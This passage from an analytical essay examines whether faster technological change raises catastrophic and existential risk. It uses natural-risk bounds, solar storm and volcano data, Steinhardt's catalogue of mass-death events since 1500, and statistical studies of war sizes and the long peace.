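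### Flint's argument and the charge of circularity

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Alex Flint argues that history does give a reason to expect more danger. Humans have gained a great deal of power over the past few millennia, and he thinks existential risk is much higher now than it was before. He leaves AI out of his estimate of current risk to avoid assuming his conclusion. He expects AI to bring another quick gain in power, and argues that we should therefore presume it will raise the risk again. He acknowledges that some rapid gains in power have lowered existential risk, and that a gain might be safe if it came slowly enough for wisdom to keep pace.

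A commenter replied that the argument is circular. No technology has ever caused an existential catastrophe, and until about 1945 hardly anyone thought that one could. The commenter's example was Michael Faraday, whose nineteenth-century research on electricity caused no such catastrophe. Only someone who already believes that AI is an existential risk would agree that Faraday raised existential risk by preparing the way for AI, so his work can't be evidence for that belief.

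Flint answered that no one could ever cite a past existential catastrophe, because it would have left nobody to discuss it. Bioweapons haven't caused one, yet people reasonably regard them as a danger. He would judge the risk at any moment by how close humanity comes to disaster and how badly it coordinates. He also insisted that both a dangerous technology and its precursors add to the risk.

The reply is fair within its limits, but it loses the simplicity that made the original argument attractive. Flint originally relied only on a historical trend. To defend that trend, he has to judge technologies one at a time, so the trend becomes a summary of those judgements.

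Part of the argument holds even if AI poses no risk. Before 1945, no government could have killed a large part of humanity within a day, and now more than one can. Technology also protects people from natural hazards, but humanity's survival record limits how much this protection can reduce extinction risk. Eliminating every natural extinction risk would lower the annual probability of extinction by at most 1 in 67,000, at 95 percent confidence. If new technologies add more than that, total extinction risk has risen since foraging times.

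Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to suggest how easily that could happen. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than twenty times the natural bound. Both inputs are guesses, and one frightening year doesn't give an average annual risk. But the natural risk is so small that the nuclear risk could still be larger even if the guesses were far too high.

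Flint's comparison does not support the claim about speed. It sets a past in which humans had little power against a present in which they have a lot, and it would look the same if danger depended only on the level of technology and not on how fast people reached it. The comparison also rests mainly on one invention. The steam engine, the telegraph and antibiotics also greatly increased human power, but it would be hard to name an existential risk that any of them brought without tracing it through some later technology, which is the step the commenter objected to.

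### Is this a uniquely dangerous time?

The idea of a "time of perils" is usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, separate it into two claims. The first is that extinction risk is higher now than ever before, which they say people rarely dispute. The second is that the risk will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

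Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, mostly argues against the prediction that risk will fall. People who think the present risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should keep rising. On that view, this century is more dangerous than earlier ones, but not uniquely so.

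Thorstad examines several reasons to expect safety and finds each too weak. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, perhaps by uniting. But a world government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and about six times as many as China or India. Thorstad grants that such a government would help, but thinks the risk would have to fall far more than twentyfold. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and eruptions, which are a small part of the total risk. It would do less against an engineered disease or a hostile AI, since anything able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars. He leaves aside whether AI itself might end the danger.

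Jebari and Adler hope for world governance because they think it would make great-power wars and arms races less likely. They cite a guess by the political scientist Alexander Wendt that a world state will emerge within about 200 years. Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. At a risk of one in six per century, that chance is 69 percent over two centuries but only 16 percent over ten.

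If change causes danger, as step 2 of the argument claims, the hazard rate would stay high until change slowed down or each change became safer. Speed alone gives no reason to expect either, so we should expect doubts like Thorstad's.

### When the hazard stays the same and the harm grows

The bounds on natural risk apply only to hazards that are no worse now than they were for our ancestors. Solar storms and volcanic eruptions are no more frequent than they used to be, but they can now damage power lines, satellites and cables.

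In a large solar storm, the Sun throws out billions of tons of charged particles that disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance drives electric currents through the ground and into long power lines. These currents saturate the iron cores of transformers, which heats the transformers and makes them draw more power than usual. Voltage then drops across the network. Switches disconnect equipment to protect it, which can bring down the rest of the grid.

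The largest well-studied solar storm, the Carrington Event of 1859, damaged telegraph systems, but there were no electrical grids for it to disrupt. Another severe storm struck North America in 1921, when the grid was still undeveloped, and according to *Emergency fueling unit for means of heavy transport affected by electromagnetic pulse* it had no catastrophic consequences. In March 1989, a storm cut power to 6 million customers in Quebec for almost nine hours. In July 2012, spacecraft observed an eruption from the Sun that might have produced a storm as large as the Carrington Event if it had hit the Earth.

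Estimates of how often a Carrington-sized storm occurs range from once in 49 years to once in 333, with a median of 93, according to *Extreme solar events* (2022). *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* (Oughton, Hapgood and colleagues, 2018) reports chances of roughly 1 to 10 percent per decade. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistical curve. One pair of researchers got 10.3 percent from a heavy-tailed power law and 3 percent from a lognormal distribution, under which extreme events are rarer.

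Estimates of the damage vary even more. The insurance market Lloyd's of London put the cost at $0.6 to $2.6 trillion if 20 to 40 million people in North America lost power for 16 days to two years. An earlier paper by Oughton and co-authors put the loss from power failures across the United States at $7 to $42 billion a day, so the total depends mostly on how long the blackout lasts. Neither estimate measures deaths. To kill 1 percent of humanity, a blackout would presumably have to stop food and water from reaching hundreds of millions of people for weeks or more.

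Technology can also reduce the harm. Oughton and colleagues estimate that a once-in-a-century geomagnetic storm would cost Britain up to £15.9 billion with no forecasting, £2.9 billion with the forecasting available in 2018, and £0.9 billion with better satellites, because a warning gives grid operators time to protect their equipment. But engineers have also introduced several new weaknesses, and *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* concludes that such a storm would probably do more harm now than in 1859, even though optical fibres are much less sensitive to it than the old telegraph wires.

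Volcanoes show the same change. When Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland erupted in 2010, its ash closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was a hundred times larger but cost about $740 million in 2021 money. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, use this contrast to argue that location now matters as much as size. They list seven "pinch points" where moderate volcanoes are near important trade routes, factories or cables. One is the Strait of Malacca, which carries 40 percent of world trade, and another is northern Taiwan, where one company makes over 90 percent of the most advanced computer chips.

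In 2006, an earthquake set off underwater landslides that damaged nine of the eleven undersea telecommunications cables in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Hong Kong's communications capacity fell to 20 percent, and financial trading in Korea stopped. The repairs occupied 40 percent of the world's cable ships for seven weeks, according to *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network*.

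These disruptions were expensive but far below the 1 percent line. Eyjafjallajökull cost more than Pinatubo, but it killed hardly anyone, while Pinatubo killed several hundred people. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 study of regional resilience, takes a more traditional view than Mani and colleagues do. It finds that the direct effects of eruptions are most relevant to global catastrophe in the two largest size classes, which include eruptions as large as Tambora's in 1815 and larger.

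Humanity's survival record allows a rough check on how much modern conditions would have to raise a natural extinction risk for it to reach a claimed level. Suppose someone claims that a naturally occurring disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, because air travel would spread it everywhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, for this to be true, travel and other modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on their tightest bound. Modern conditions would then account for nearly all of the claimed risk.

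Some protective technologies could be more dangerous than the hazards they protect against. Thorstad reports that leading writers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose research into deflecting asteroids. Deflection equipment would also be useful for mining and war, and people might be more likely to use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

### Fragility that builds up from harmless inventions

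David Manheim generalizes from cases like these in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. Bostrom's urn model illustrates the danger of a single very destructive technology. Manheim argues that a civilization could also collapse as it accumulates beneficial technologies, because new technologies depend on older ones and a failure in one place can spread. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

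He starts from a simple formula. If a system needs all of its $N$ parts and part $i$ fails with probability $F_i$, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - F_i)$$

He gives the example of a traditional farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and software on distant servers, and its neighbours need the same ones. If each part has a 1 percent chance of failing, a system of three parts fails 3 percent of the time, and a system of a hundred parts fails 63 percent.

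By the same formula, the whole system would fail only 1 percent of the time if it were designed with an independent, equally reliable backup for each of the hundred parts. Manheim accepts that engineers have made computer networks very robust in this way, but he doubts that they will do so everywhere. A company that invests in backups bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Engineers can also prepare only for the failures they expect. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, car makers learned that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory.

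For fragility to end in collapse, several further things have to be true:

- People can't return to simpler methods, because the old equipment and skills have gone.
- Failures are rare enough that complexity builds up far beyond what anyone could repair before a large failure exposes it.
- When a large failure does come, it spreads from system to system or hits many systems at once.

Manheim offers some evidence for each, but his examples are all failures from which people recovered, many within days. Nobody has measured whether the world as a whole is becoming more fragile. A world with many suppliers and fast transport can also get help to a stricken region faster than one in which each village depends on its own harvest.

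His point about rare failures does give speed a role, because faster growth means more equipment is built between one rare event and the next. Large solar storms come about once in 93 years, whatever people do. In the farming era, when world output doubled every 900 years or so, about ten such storms came with every doubling. Now output doubles about five times between storms. Most of the equipment that the next one strikes will never have been through a storm of that size, and its owners will know its weaknesses only from calculation and smaller events.

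### What expert estimates rest on

Toby Ord has published the best-known estimates that separate natural from technological risk. For the next hundred years, he puts natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 and total existential risk at 1 in 6 (quoted in Thorstad). By these estimates, more than 99.9 percent of the risk comes from people. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his view that since the first atomic bomb, humanity has been a greater threat to itself than nature is.

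The two figures are based on very different evidence. A natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century is about 1 in a million per year, just under the tightest bound from the survival record. A risk a hundred times higher would be hard to reconcile with 200,000 years of human survival. The figure of 1 in 6 is a judgement, and most of it concerns AI and engineered diseases that don't exist yet. It is equivalent to about 0.18 percent a year. Even if that rate had applied since 1945, humanity would have had an 86 percent chance of surviving until now, so our survival hardly helps us choose between Ord's estimate and no risk at all.

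Other experts have given figures of the same order. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100, though people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50 percent chance that civilization will collapse by 2100, but humanity might survive such a collapse.

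Technology looks much less dominant as a source of lesser catastrophes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts Clancy reports, subject experts rated engineered pathogens less than twice as likely as natural ones to kill more than 1 percent of humanity between 2030 and 2050. After 2050, they rated natural pathogens slightly more likely to do so. Natural diseases have killed more than 1 percent of humanity before, so forecasters have a base rate for them that is not low.

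Estimating the chance of extinction also requires guessing how a catastrophe that kills many people could go on to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Two forecasters can agree on the chance of a nuclear war but differ a hundredfold on the chance of extinction from one, if the first thinks one such war in ten would kill everyone and the second thinks one in a thousand would.

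## Counts of mass-death events since 1500

Catastrophes at the 1 percent level, unlike human extinction, have happened often enough to count. If faster technological change brings more of them, they should have become more frequent as growth sped up. Steinhardt looked for such a trend in his 2023 blog post *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* and found no clear one.

### Steinhardt's catalogue

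Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He left out technological disasters because they killed far fewer people. He also left out genocides, since many coincided with wars whose death tolls already include them.

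Seventeen of the 85 events killed at least 1 percent of humanity and lasted less than a decade. Steinhardt calls these "strict catastrophes". His draft of the post, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives their dates and death tolls. Eleven of the 17 have occurred since 1500.

| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic in Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% |
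| Deccan famine in India | 1630–1632 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine in India | 1783–1784 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine in India | 1789–1793 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 17 million | 1.2% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% |
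| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% |

The six earlier events are the Qin wars of unification in China, the Plague of Justinian, the An Lushan Rebellion, and three disasters between 1315 and 1353, the last of which was the Black Death. Eight of the seventeen are famines.

Several events since 1500 are close enough to the limits that small changes would alter the count. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 killed 29 million of the world's 2.97 billion people, or 0.98 percent, so one million more deaths would have put it on the list. The First World War would drop off the list if its death toll were 18 million, the figure in an older table in Steinhardt's draft. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed 2.2 percent of humanity but fails the time limit because it lasted fourteen years, even though its worst decade probably killed more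 than 1 percent. The older table also lists four Chinese famines between 1810 and 1849, which together killed 45 million people, as a single entry. Because that entry spans 39 years, none of the four counts as a strict catastrophe, although each killed about 1 percent of humanity on average.

Many of these events also had several causes, and some helped to cause others. According to the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate drove infected rodents out of Asia's mountains, while famine had already weakened people in Europe. Famine also contributed to the unrest behind the Taiping Rebellion, and many of the resulting deaths came from drought, hunger and disease. Steinhardt's larger list includes the rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine. Statistical tests that treat each event as independent therefore overstate how much we can learn from the list.

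### How the rate falls with severity

Steinhardt estimates a rate of about 0.2 percent a year for events that kill a tenth of humanity, based on his rule that frequency falls in proportion to severity. No event since 1500 has come close to killing that share. Only two earlier events exceeded it, the Black Death (27 percent) and the Plague of Justinian (15 percent).

A pseudonymous commenter in the online discussion *The rate of catastrophes appears roughly constant over time* (2023) thought it silly to forecast the next 25 years from two epidemics roughly 500 and 1,500 years ago. Steinhardt forecasts a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity in that period. Two such events in the 2,250 years since the Qin wars would give a chance of about 2 percent. The difference is small for a question this uncertain, but neither figure accounts for modern medicine or weapons.

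The rule also doesn't match the record for smaller events. It implies that events killing at least 0.1 percent of humanity happen about every five years, but the recorded rate is less than one a decade. Steinhardt suggests that the true curve may have a different shape, or that many smaller events are missing from the lists.

### Testing for a constant rate

Steinhardt counted catastrophes in each decade and ran two tests on the counts for 1500 to 1900. The Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the count in one decade is correlated with the counts in later ones, gave a p-value of 0.36. The Wald–Wolfowitz test, which checks whether high and low decades occur in random order, gave 0.26. If the rate were constant, patterns at least this irregular would turn up about a third and a quarter of the time, respectively, so he could not reject a constant rate.

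This is weak evidence that the rate was constant, because with so few events a considerable rise could go undetected. The larger list has 51 events since 1500, at most 31 of them before 1900. If there were 30 before 1900 and the true rate doubled in 1700, a simple comparison of the two centuries before 1700 with the two after, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would miss the doubling about 40 percent of the time. Steinhardt's tests would probably miss it more often, since they are designed to detect any irregular pattern, not specifically a rise.

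Only seven events in those centuries meet the strict definition of a catastrophe, three before 1700 and four after. With so few events, the comparison is almost useless. It would detect a rise only if all seven had happened after 1700, and even if the rate had quadrupled, the chance of that would be only 21 percent.

Steinhardt calls his analysis inconclusive on whether the rate changes over time. His test period also includes 1850 to 1900, which is part of a peak he sees in the same data.

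### The peak between 1850 and 1950

Four strict catastrophes happened between 1900 and 1950, compared with seven in the previous four centuries. If the rate had been constant from 1500 to 1950, the chance of at least four of the eleven falling in the last fifty years would be about 3 percent. That chance rises to 9 percent if the First World War and the influenza that began in its final year count as one event. Both figures make the evidence for a real rise look stronger than it is, because 1900 was chosen as the dividing line after the data had been examined.

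Steinhardt suspects that the peak comes from reporting bias. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type of event, including famines, which better technology should have made rarer. His larger list has 29 events between the year 0 and 1500 and 51 since then, a fivefold increase in the rate that few people would believe is real. The two Mexican epidemics are on the list because Spaniards and their subjects wrote about them, but an equally deadly epidemic in the Americas a few centuries earlier could have left no written record.

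This explanation works better for the larger list than for the strict one. In 1750, an event needed fewer than 800,000 deaths to reach 0.1 percent of humanity, and historians could easily have missed a regional famine of that size. It needed almost 8 million to reach 1 percent. Historians may be badly wrong about the death toll of an eighteenth-century disaster that large, but they are less likely to have missed it altogether.

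The peak may also be partly real. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that the catastrophes since the mid-nineteenth century were independent of the industrial revolution. Steinhardt writes that no technology has yet caused a catastrophe at this level, but he classifies both world wars under war, and neither could have killed so many people without railways and mass-produced weapons. His claim is true of technological accidents but much harder to defend if it includes technology as a contributing cause.

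### The decline of famine and the calm since 1950

On the larger list, the number of events fell from 16 in the first half of the twentieth century (nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics) to three in the second half (the Great Chinese Famine, the Korean War and one epidemic). Better records cannot explain this drop. If the events were independent and the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. COVID-19 is the only later event that Steinhardt mentions.

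A decline in famines accounts for most of the fall. Steinhardt credits better food production and storage, and hopes the improvement will last. If it does, the base rate of 2 percent a year is too high for the future. Excluding the six famines leaves five strict catastrophes since 1500, or about 1 percent a year.

Technology alone doesn't prevent famine, however. Railways can carry grain out of a starving district as well as into it. Steinhardt notes that bad government policy contributed to many of the famines on his list, and the Great Chinese Famine happened in the age of railways and chemical fertilizer. One commenter retells a story from *Late Victorian Holocausts* about a British governor in India who prevented mass starvation after a crop failure by moving food to the hungry and reducing taxes and exports. London rebuked him for the cost, and his successors let millions die in later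 crop failures.

Steinhardt attributes the decline in major wars to the Pax Americana, the relative peace among great powers under American dominance since 1945. He considers this peace less secure than the gains against famine and thinks growing international tensions may already be undoing it.

### Catastrophes per decade and per doubling

Steinhardt doubts that doublings of world output are a better measure of time than years, but he doesn't compare the two. What We Owe the Future found only two long-run estimates of world output that come close to best practice, Angus Maddison's and De Long's. Hanson also used De Long's figures. The comparison below uses the preferred series in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which ends in 2000. Growth since then adds 1.2 doublings to the last row.

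| Period | Strict catastrophes | Per decade | Doublings of output | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 | 7 | 0.18 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 1900–1950 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1950–2026 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The change-based clock fits the counts well up to 1950. Catastrophes per decade more than quadrupled after 1900, while catastrophes per doubling barely changed. The split of seven catastrophes before 1900 and four between 1900 and 1950 is about ten times as probable under a constant rate per doubling as under a constant rate per year.

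After 1950 it fits badly. At the earlier rate per doubling, about eight catastrophes should have happened since then. If every doubling were equally dangerous, the chance that all eleven events would fall in the first 6.1 of the 10.6 doublings is

$$\left(\frac{6.1}{10.6}\right)^{11} \approx 0.2\%$$

If every year were equally dangerous, the corresponding chance is

$$\left(\frac{450}{526}\right)^{11} \approx 18\%$$

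Over the whole period, the split of seven, four and none is about eight times as probable if events occur at a constant rate per year as it is if they occur at a constant rate per doubling of output. This modest advantage depends on which borderline events are counted. Including the Great Chinese Famine would reduce the ratio to less than three to one. Leaving that famine out but adding the Taiping Rebellion and all four Chinese famines of the early nineteenth century would raise it to almost 200 to one.

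Other measures of change don't help the argument much. The chance of all eleven events falling before 1950 is about 0.1 percent using De Long's series without his allowance for new kinds of goods, and about 0.4 percent using doublings of world population.

Steinhardt's own example compares the time since 1900 with the nineteen centuries before it. The strict list has twelve catastrophes from the year 0 to 1900 and four since, so the yearly rate has risen about fivefold. That is between no rise, which equal danger per year would imply, and the sixteenfold rise that equal danger per doubling would imply. If the lists omit some early catastrophes, the true rise is smaller.

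### What could rescue the change-based clock

Because the world's population has grown, a catastrophe that killed 1 percent of it would have meant about 5 million deaths in 1500 and would mean more than 80 million now. A famine in one region could reach that threshold in 1770, but one that killed as many people today would fall far short. A commenter in *Can a war cause human extinction*, an online discussion about estimating the risk from war, objects to measuring wars by the share of humanity they kill and points out that scholars of international relations rarely do so.

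The calm since 1950 also appears when events are measured by deaths instead of share of humanity. On the strict list, four events between 1500 and 1900 killed at least 10 million people, as did all four between 1900 and 1950. Since 1950, the Great Chinese Famine has done so, and COVID-19 probably has too. This count excludes AIDS, which has killed 42 million people, but over four decades. There were about 0.9 such events per doubling before 1900, 2.1 in the next half-century and 0.4 since. Share of humanity is also the better measure of extinction risk, because a larger population can lose more people and still recover.

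The case against the change-based clock depends almost entirely on the years since 1950. More than 40 percent of the doublings since 1500 happened in that period, so a single fortunate circumstance, such as the Pax Americana, could distort the comparison. Fast growth makes this problem unavoidable because it puts many doublings in one political era.

Without the famines, there were two strict catastrophes before 1900, three between 1900 and 1950, and none since. Doublings of output then fit the counts slightly better than years do, by less than two to one. Five events are too few to choose between the clocks, but much of the evidence against the change-based clock seems to come from famine, which people have learned to control.

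New technology may have made the world more dangerous while better farming, medicine and government prevented the resulting deaths. The count of catastrophes reflects only the net effect. This possibility doesn't support the claim that catastrophes have become more frequent, because prevented catastrophes did not happen. But it matters for forecasts if the protection covers only old dangers, since grain stores, for example, would not help against an engineered virus.

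Epidemics are a natural place to look for such a hidden rise. The larger list includes two in the first half of the twentieth century, one in the second half, and COVID-19 since then. Medicine improved enormously over that time, so the steady count might mean that the underlying danger grew. It might equally mean that medicine made little difference to the largest epidemics, and four events are too few to tell.

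No strict catastrophe has occurred since 1950, but a nuclear war would be one. Even if such a war had a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, there would be a 47 percent chance of avoiding one for 76 years. At 95 percent confidence, the record since 1950 rules out only an average rate of catastrophes above 3.9 percent a year. The rate between 1500 and 1900 was about 1.8 percent, so the yearly danger may have doubled since then without the count showing it.

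The same bound is much stronger evidence against a fixed danger per doubling. It implies at most about 0.7 catastrophes per doubling since 1950, compared with 1.7 before 1900. Unless the figures for earlier centuries are badly wrong, each doubling has become at least 60 percent less dangerous. These data therefore contradict step 2 of the argument if it means that each unit of change carries a constant danger. A weaker version could still be true, in which change has become safer but not quickly enough to offset its greater speed.

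### Why Steinhardt expects AI to add risk

Steinhardt found no clear rise, but he expects AI to make catastrophes more frequent because it shares features with past causes of mass death, not because it is fast or new. He sorts those causes into three groups: very large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power.

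AI resembles the last two. An AI system can copy itself and adapt quickly by training on new data. Steinhardt also thinks developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150. AI might cause political unrest by putting people out of work and could help people design pathogens.

Part of this reasoning comes from the extinction of other species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34 percent of mammal species died out, compared with the 4 percent that Steinhardt would expect from the normal rate. Following a review, he attributes the extinctions mostly to humans and partly to climate change. Large mammals in the African region, which had evolved alongside humans, lost 5 percent of their species, while those in Australia and its neighbouring islands lost about two-thirds. This difference fits the idea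 that a new danger does the most harm where its victims have had no time to adapt. However, evolution is far slower than legislation or engineering, so the comparison doesn't show how much time people would need to adapt.

Steinhardt also lists reasons for optimism, including the record of earlier technologies and the possibility that AI might help with famine, climate change and poverty. He gives these reasons less weight because many technologies have had such advantages, while almost none could copy themselves, adapt and coordinate in groups.

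He estimates that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He takes the 5 percent from the catalogue and bases the 10 points on his own judgement. Other comparisons with past events give no firmer figure. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimates the share of species that die out when a much more capable species appears, with results from zero to 67 percent and a weighted average of about 7 percent.

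## Statistics of wars and epidemics

Eleven catastrophes in five centuries are too few to show whether the rate has changed. Historians have also recorded hundreds of smaller wars and epidemics, which can help us estimate how often the largest ones occur if small and large events follow the same statistical pattern.

### Richardson's two patterns

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson looked for patterns in the wars of 1820 to 1945. He claimed that wars between states begin at random, with the same chance of a new one every year, and that their sizes follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a war with $x$ deaths is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. In his model, neither the rate of new wars nor the distribution of their sizes changes over time, so any apparent trend in war is due to chance.

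Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested both claims with modern methods in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and a follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). His data cover 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and exclude civilian deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with a constant rate. The 51 largest wars fit a power law with $\alpha = 1.53$. Among these, the share of wars with more than $x$ battle deaths is proportional to $x^{-0.53}$, so multiplying $x$ by ten makes such wars only about 3.4 times as rare.

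Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, attribute the wide spread in war sizes to escalation. They compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. Because these changes multiply, two large increases in a row can turn a small war into a very large one. Simulated wars without escalation did not grow large enough to match the historical record. Civil wars tended to calm down once they had become very large, but the risk of escalation persisted in wars between states. This contrast is tentative because the interstate data cover only 18 conflicts. If this explanation is right, knowing how often wars start does little to help forecasters predict how many people they will kill.

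### Why changes in rare events take so long to detect

Suppose catastrophic wars happen at random, once in 50 years on average. The chance of having none in 80 years is

$$e^{-80/50} = e^{-1.6} \approx 20\%$$

Eighty years of peace would therefore be unsurprising even if nobody had made the world any safer.

| Average gap between catastrophic wars | Chance of none in 80 years | Quiet years needed to rule out this rate at 95 percent confidence |
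|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 4% | 75 |
| 50 years | 20% | 150 |
| 100 years | 45% | 300 |
| 200 years | 67% | 600 |

A quiet period still provides some evidence. If someone initially thinks that average gaps of 50 and 100 years are equally likely, 80 quiet years should raise their confidence in the longer gap to 69 percent.

Increases also take a long time to detect. If the average gap between catastrophes fell from 50 years to 25, a standard test would have only a 37 percent chance of detecting the change after a century, even if the old rate were known exactly. An 80 percent chance would require about 450 years of data.

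Heavy tails make death tolls even harder to interpret than counts of wars. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people and badly underestimate the average until they measured a giant.

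### The long peace since 1945

Historians call the period since the Second World War the "long peace" because few large wars have started and the great powers have avoided fighting one another directly on that scale. To test whether the underlying danger has changed, Clauset counted the largest quarter of the wars in his database, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap |
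|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates of the 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the real sizes. About 62 percent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, although nothing in the simulation made war less likely over time. About 11 percent contained a period as violent as 1914–1939.

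The 62 percent figure counts a quiet period anywhere in a simulated history, which is reasonable because scholars picked out the postwar years after seeing how peaceful they were. If someone had chosen 1940 as the starting point in advance, the postwar quiet would look less like chance. With 24 large wars spread at random over 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10 percent.

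Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to be convincing evidence of a change. If large wars kept starting once every 12.8 years, it would take about another 100 years from 2003. Even if no large war ever started again, it would take only a few decades less. He told Nautilus it would take 100 to 140 years, and that a model with information about who fights, where and why might shorten this.

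Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, use a version of the same database but reach a different conclusion. They model wars of every size, not mainly the largest, and look for the date when the distribution of battle deaths most probably changed. They find that 1950 is the most likely date and that wars were smaller afterwards. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the exact date is uncertain but the difference between the periods before and after it is clear.

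The two results are less opposed than they seem. Clauset accepts that his test can rule out only a dramatic change since the Second World War. Nygård and colleagues get more statistical power by including smaller wars, but this makes their evidence for a decline less informative about the few wars that could kill 1 percent of humanity.

### Two thousand years of conflicts

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), by the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, uses a much longer list, of 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The list includes civil wars and mass killing by some dictatorships, and its death tolls include civilians. Cirillo and Taleb calculated the average time between conflicts of a given size, first with the recorded death tolls and then with each toll scaled up by the growth in world population between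 the conflict and 2015.

| Deaths | Average wait, recorded tolls | Average wait, scaled tolls |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| At least 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
| At least 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| At least 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

They argue that sixty years without a war that kills 5 million people does not show that such wars have become less likely, since they occur 93 years apart on average. At that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52 percent.

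But the average covers two thousand years, and for most of that time the world's population was far smaller. *No peace in our time?*, an online post, argues that the scaled figures are more relevant. It cites a version of the analysis in which conflicts with 10 million scaled deaths occur every 37 years on average, and notes that none has clearly happened since the Second World War. At that rate, the chance of no such conflict in the seventy years to 2015 would be 15 percent. With the 52-year wait in the table above, it would be 26 percent. These chances make the peace look more unusual than Cirillo and Taleb suggest, but they are not low enough to show that the danger has fallen.

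Reporting bias also makes the average waits too long, since only 61 of the 565 conflicts date from before 1500. Cirillo and Taleb therefore look for a trend in frequency only in the data since 1500. They find that large conflicts in that period are consistent with a constant rate, whether or not the death tolls are scaled.

They also argue that future wars could be deadlier than the record of past wars suggests. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the average recorded toll is 17.7 million, but they estimate the true long-run average at 36.9 million. The difference comes from very large wars that are possible but have not happened. By their account, no conflict has killed more than 19 percent of humanity. The higher estimate depends on extending the pattern of past wars far beyond the largest of them, so nobody can check it directly.

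### Pinker's case for a decline

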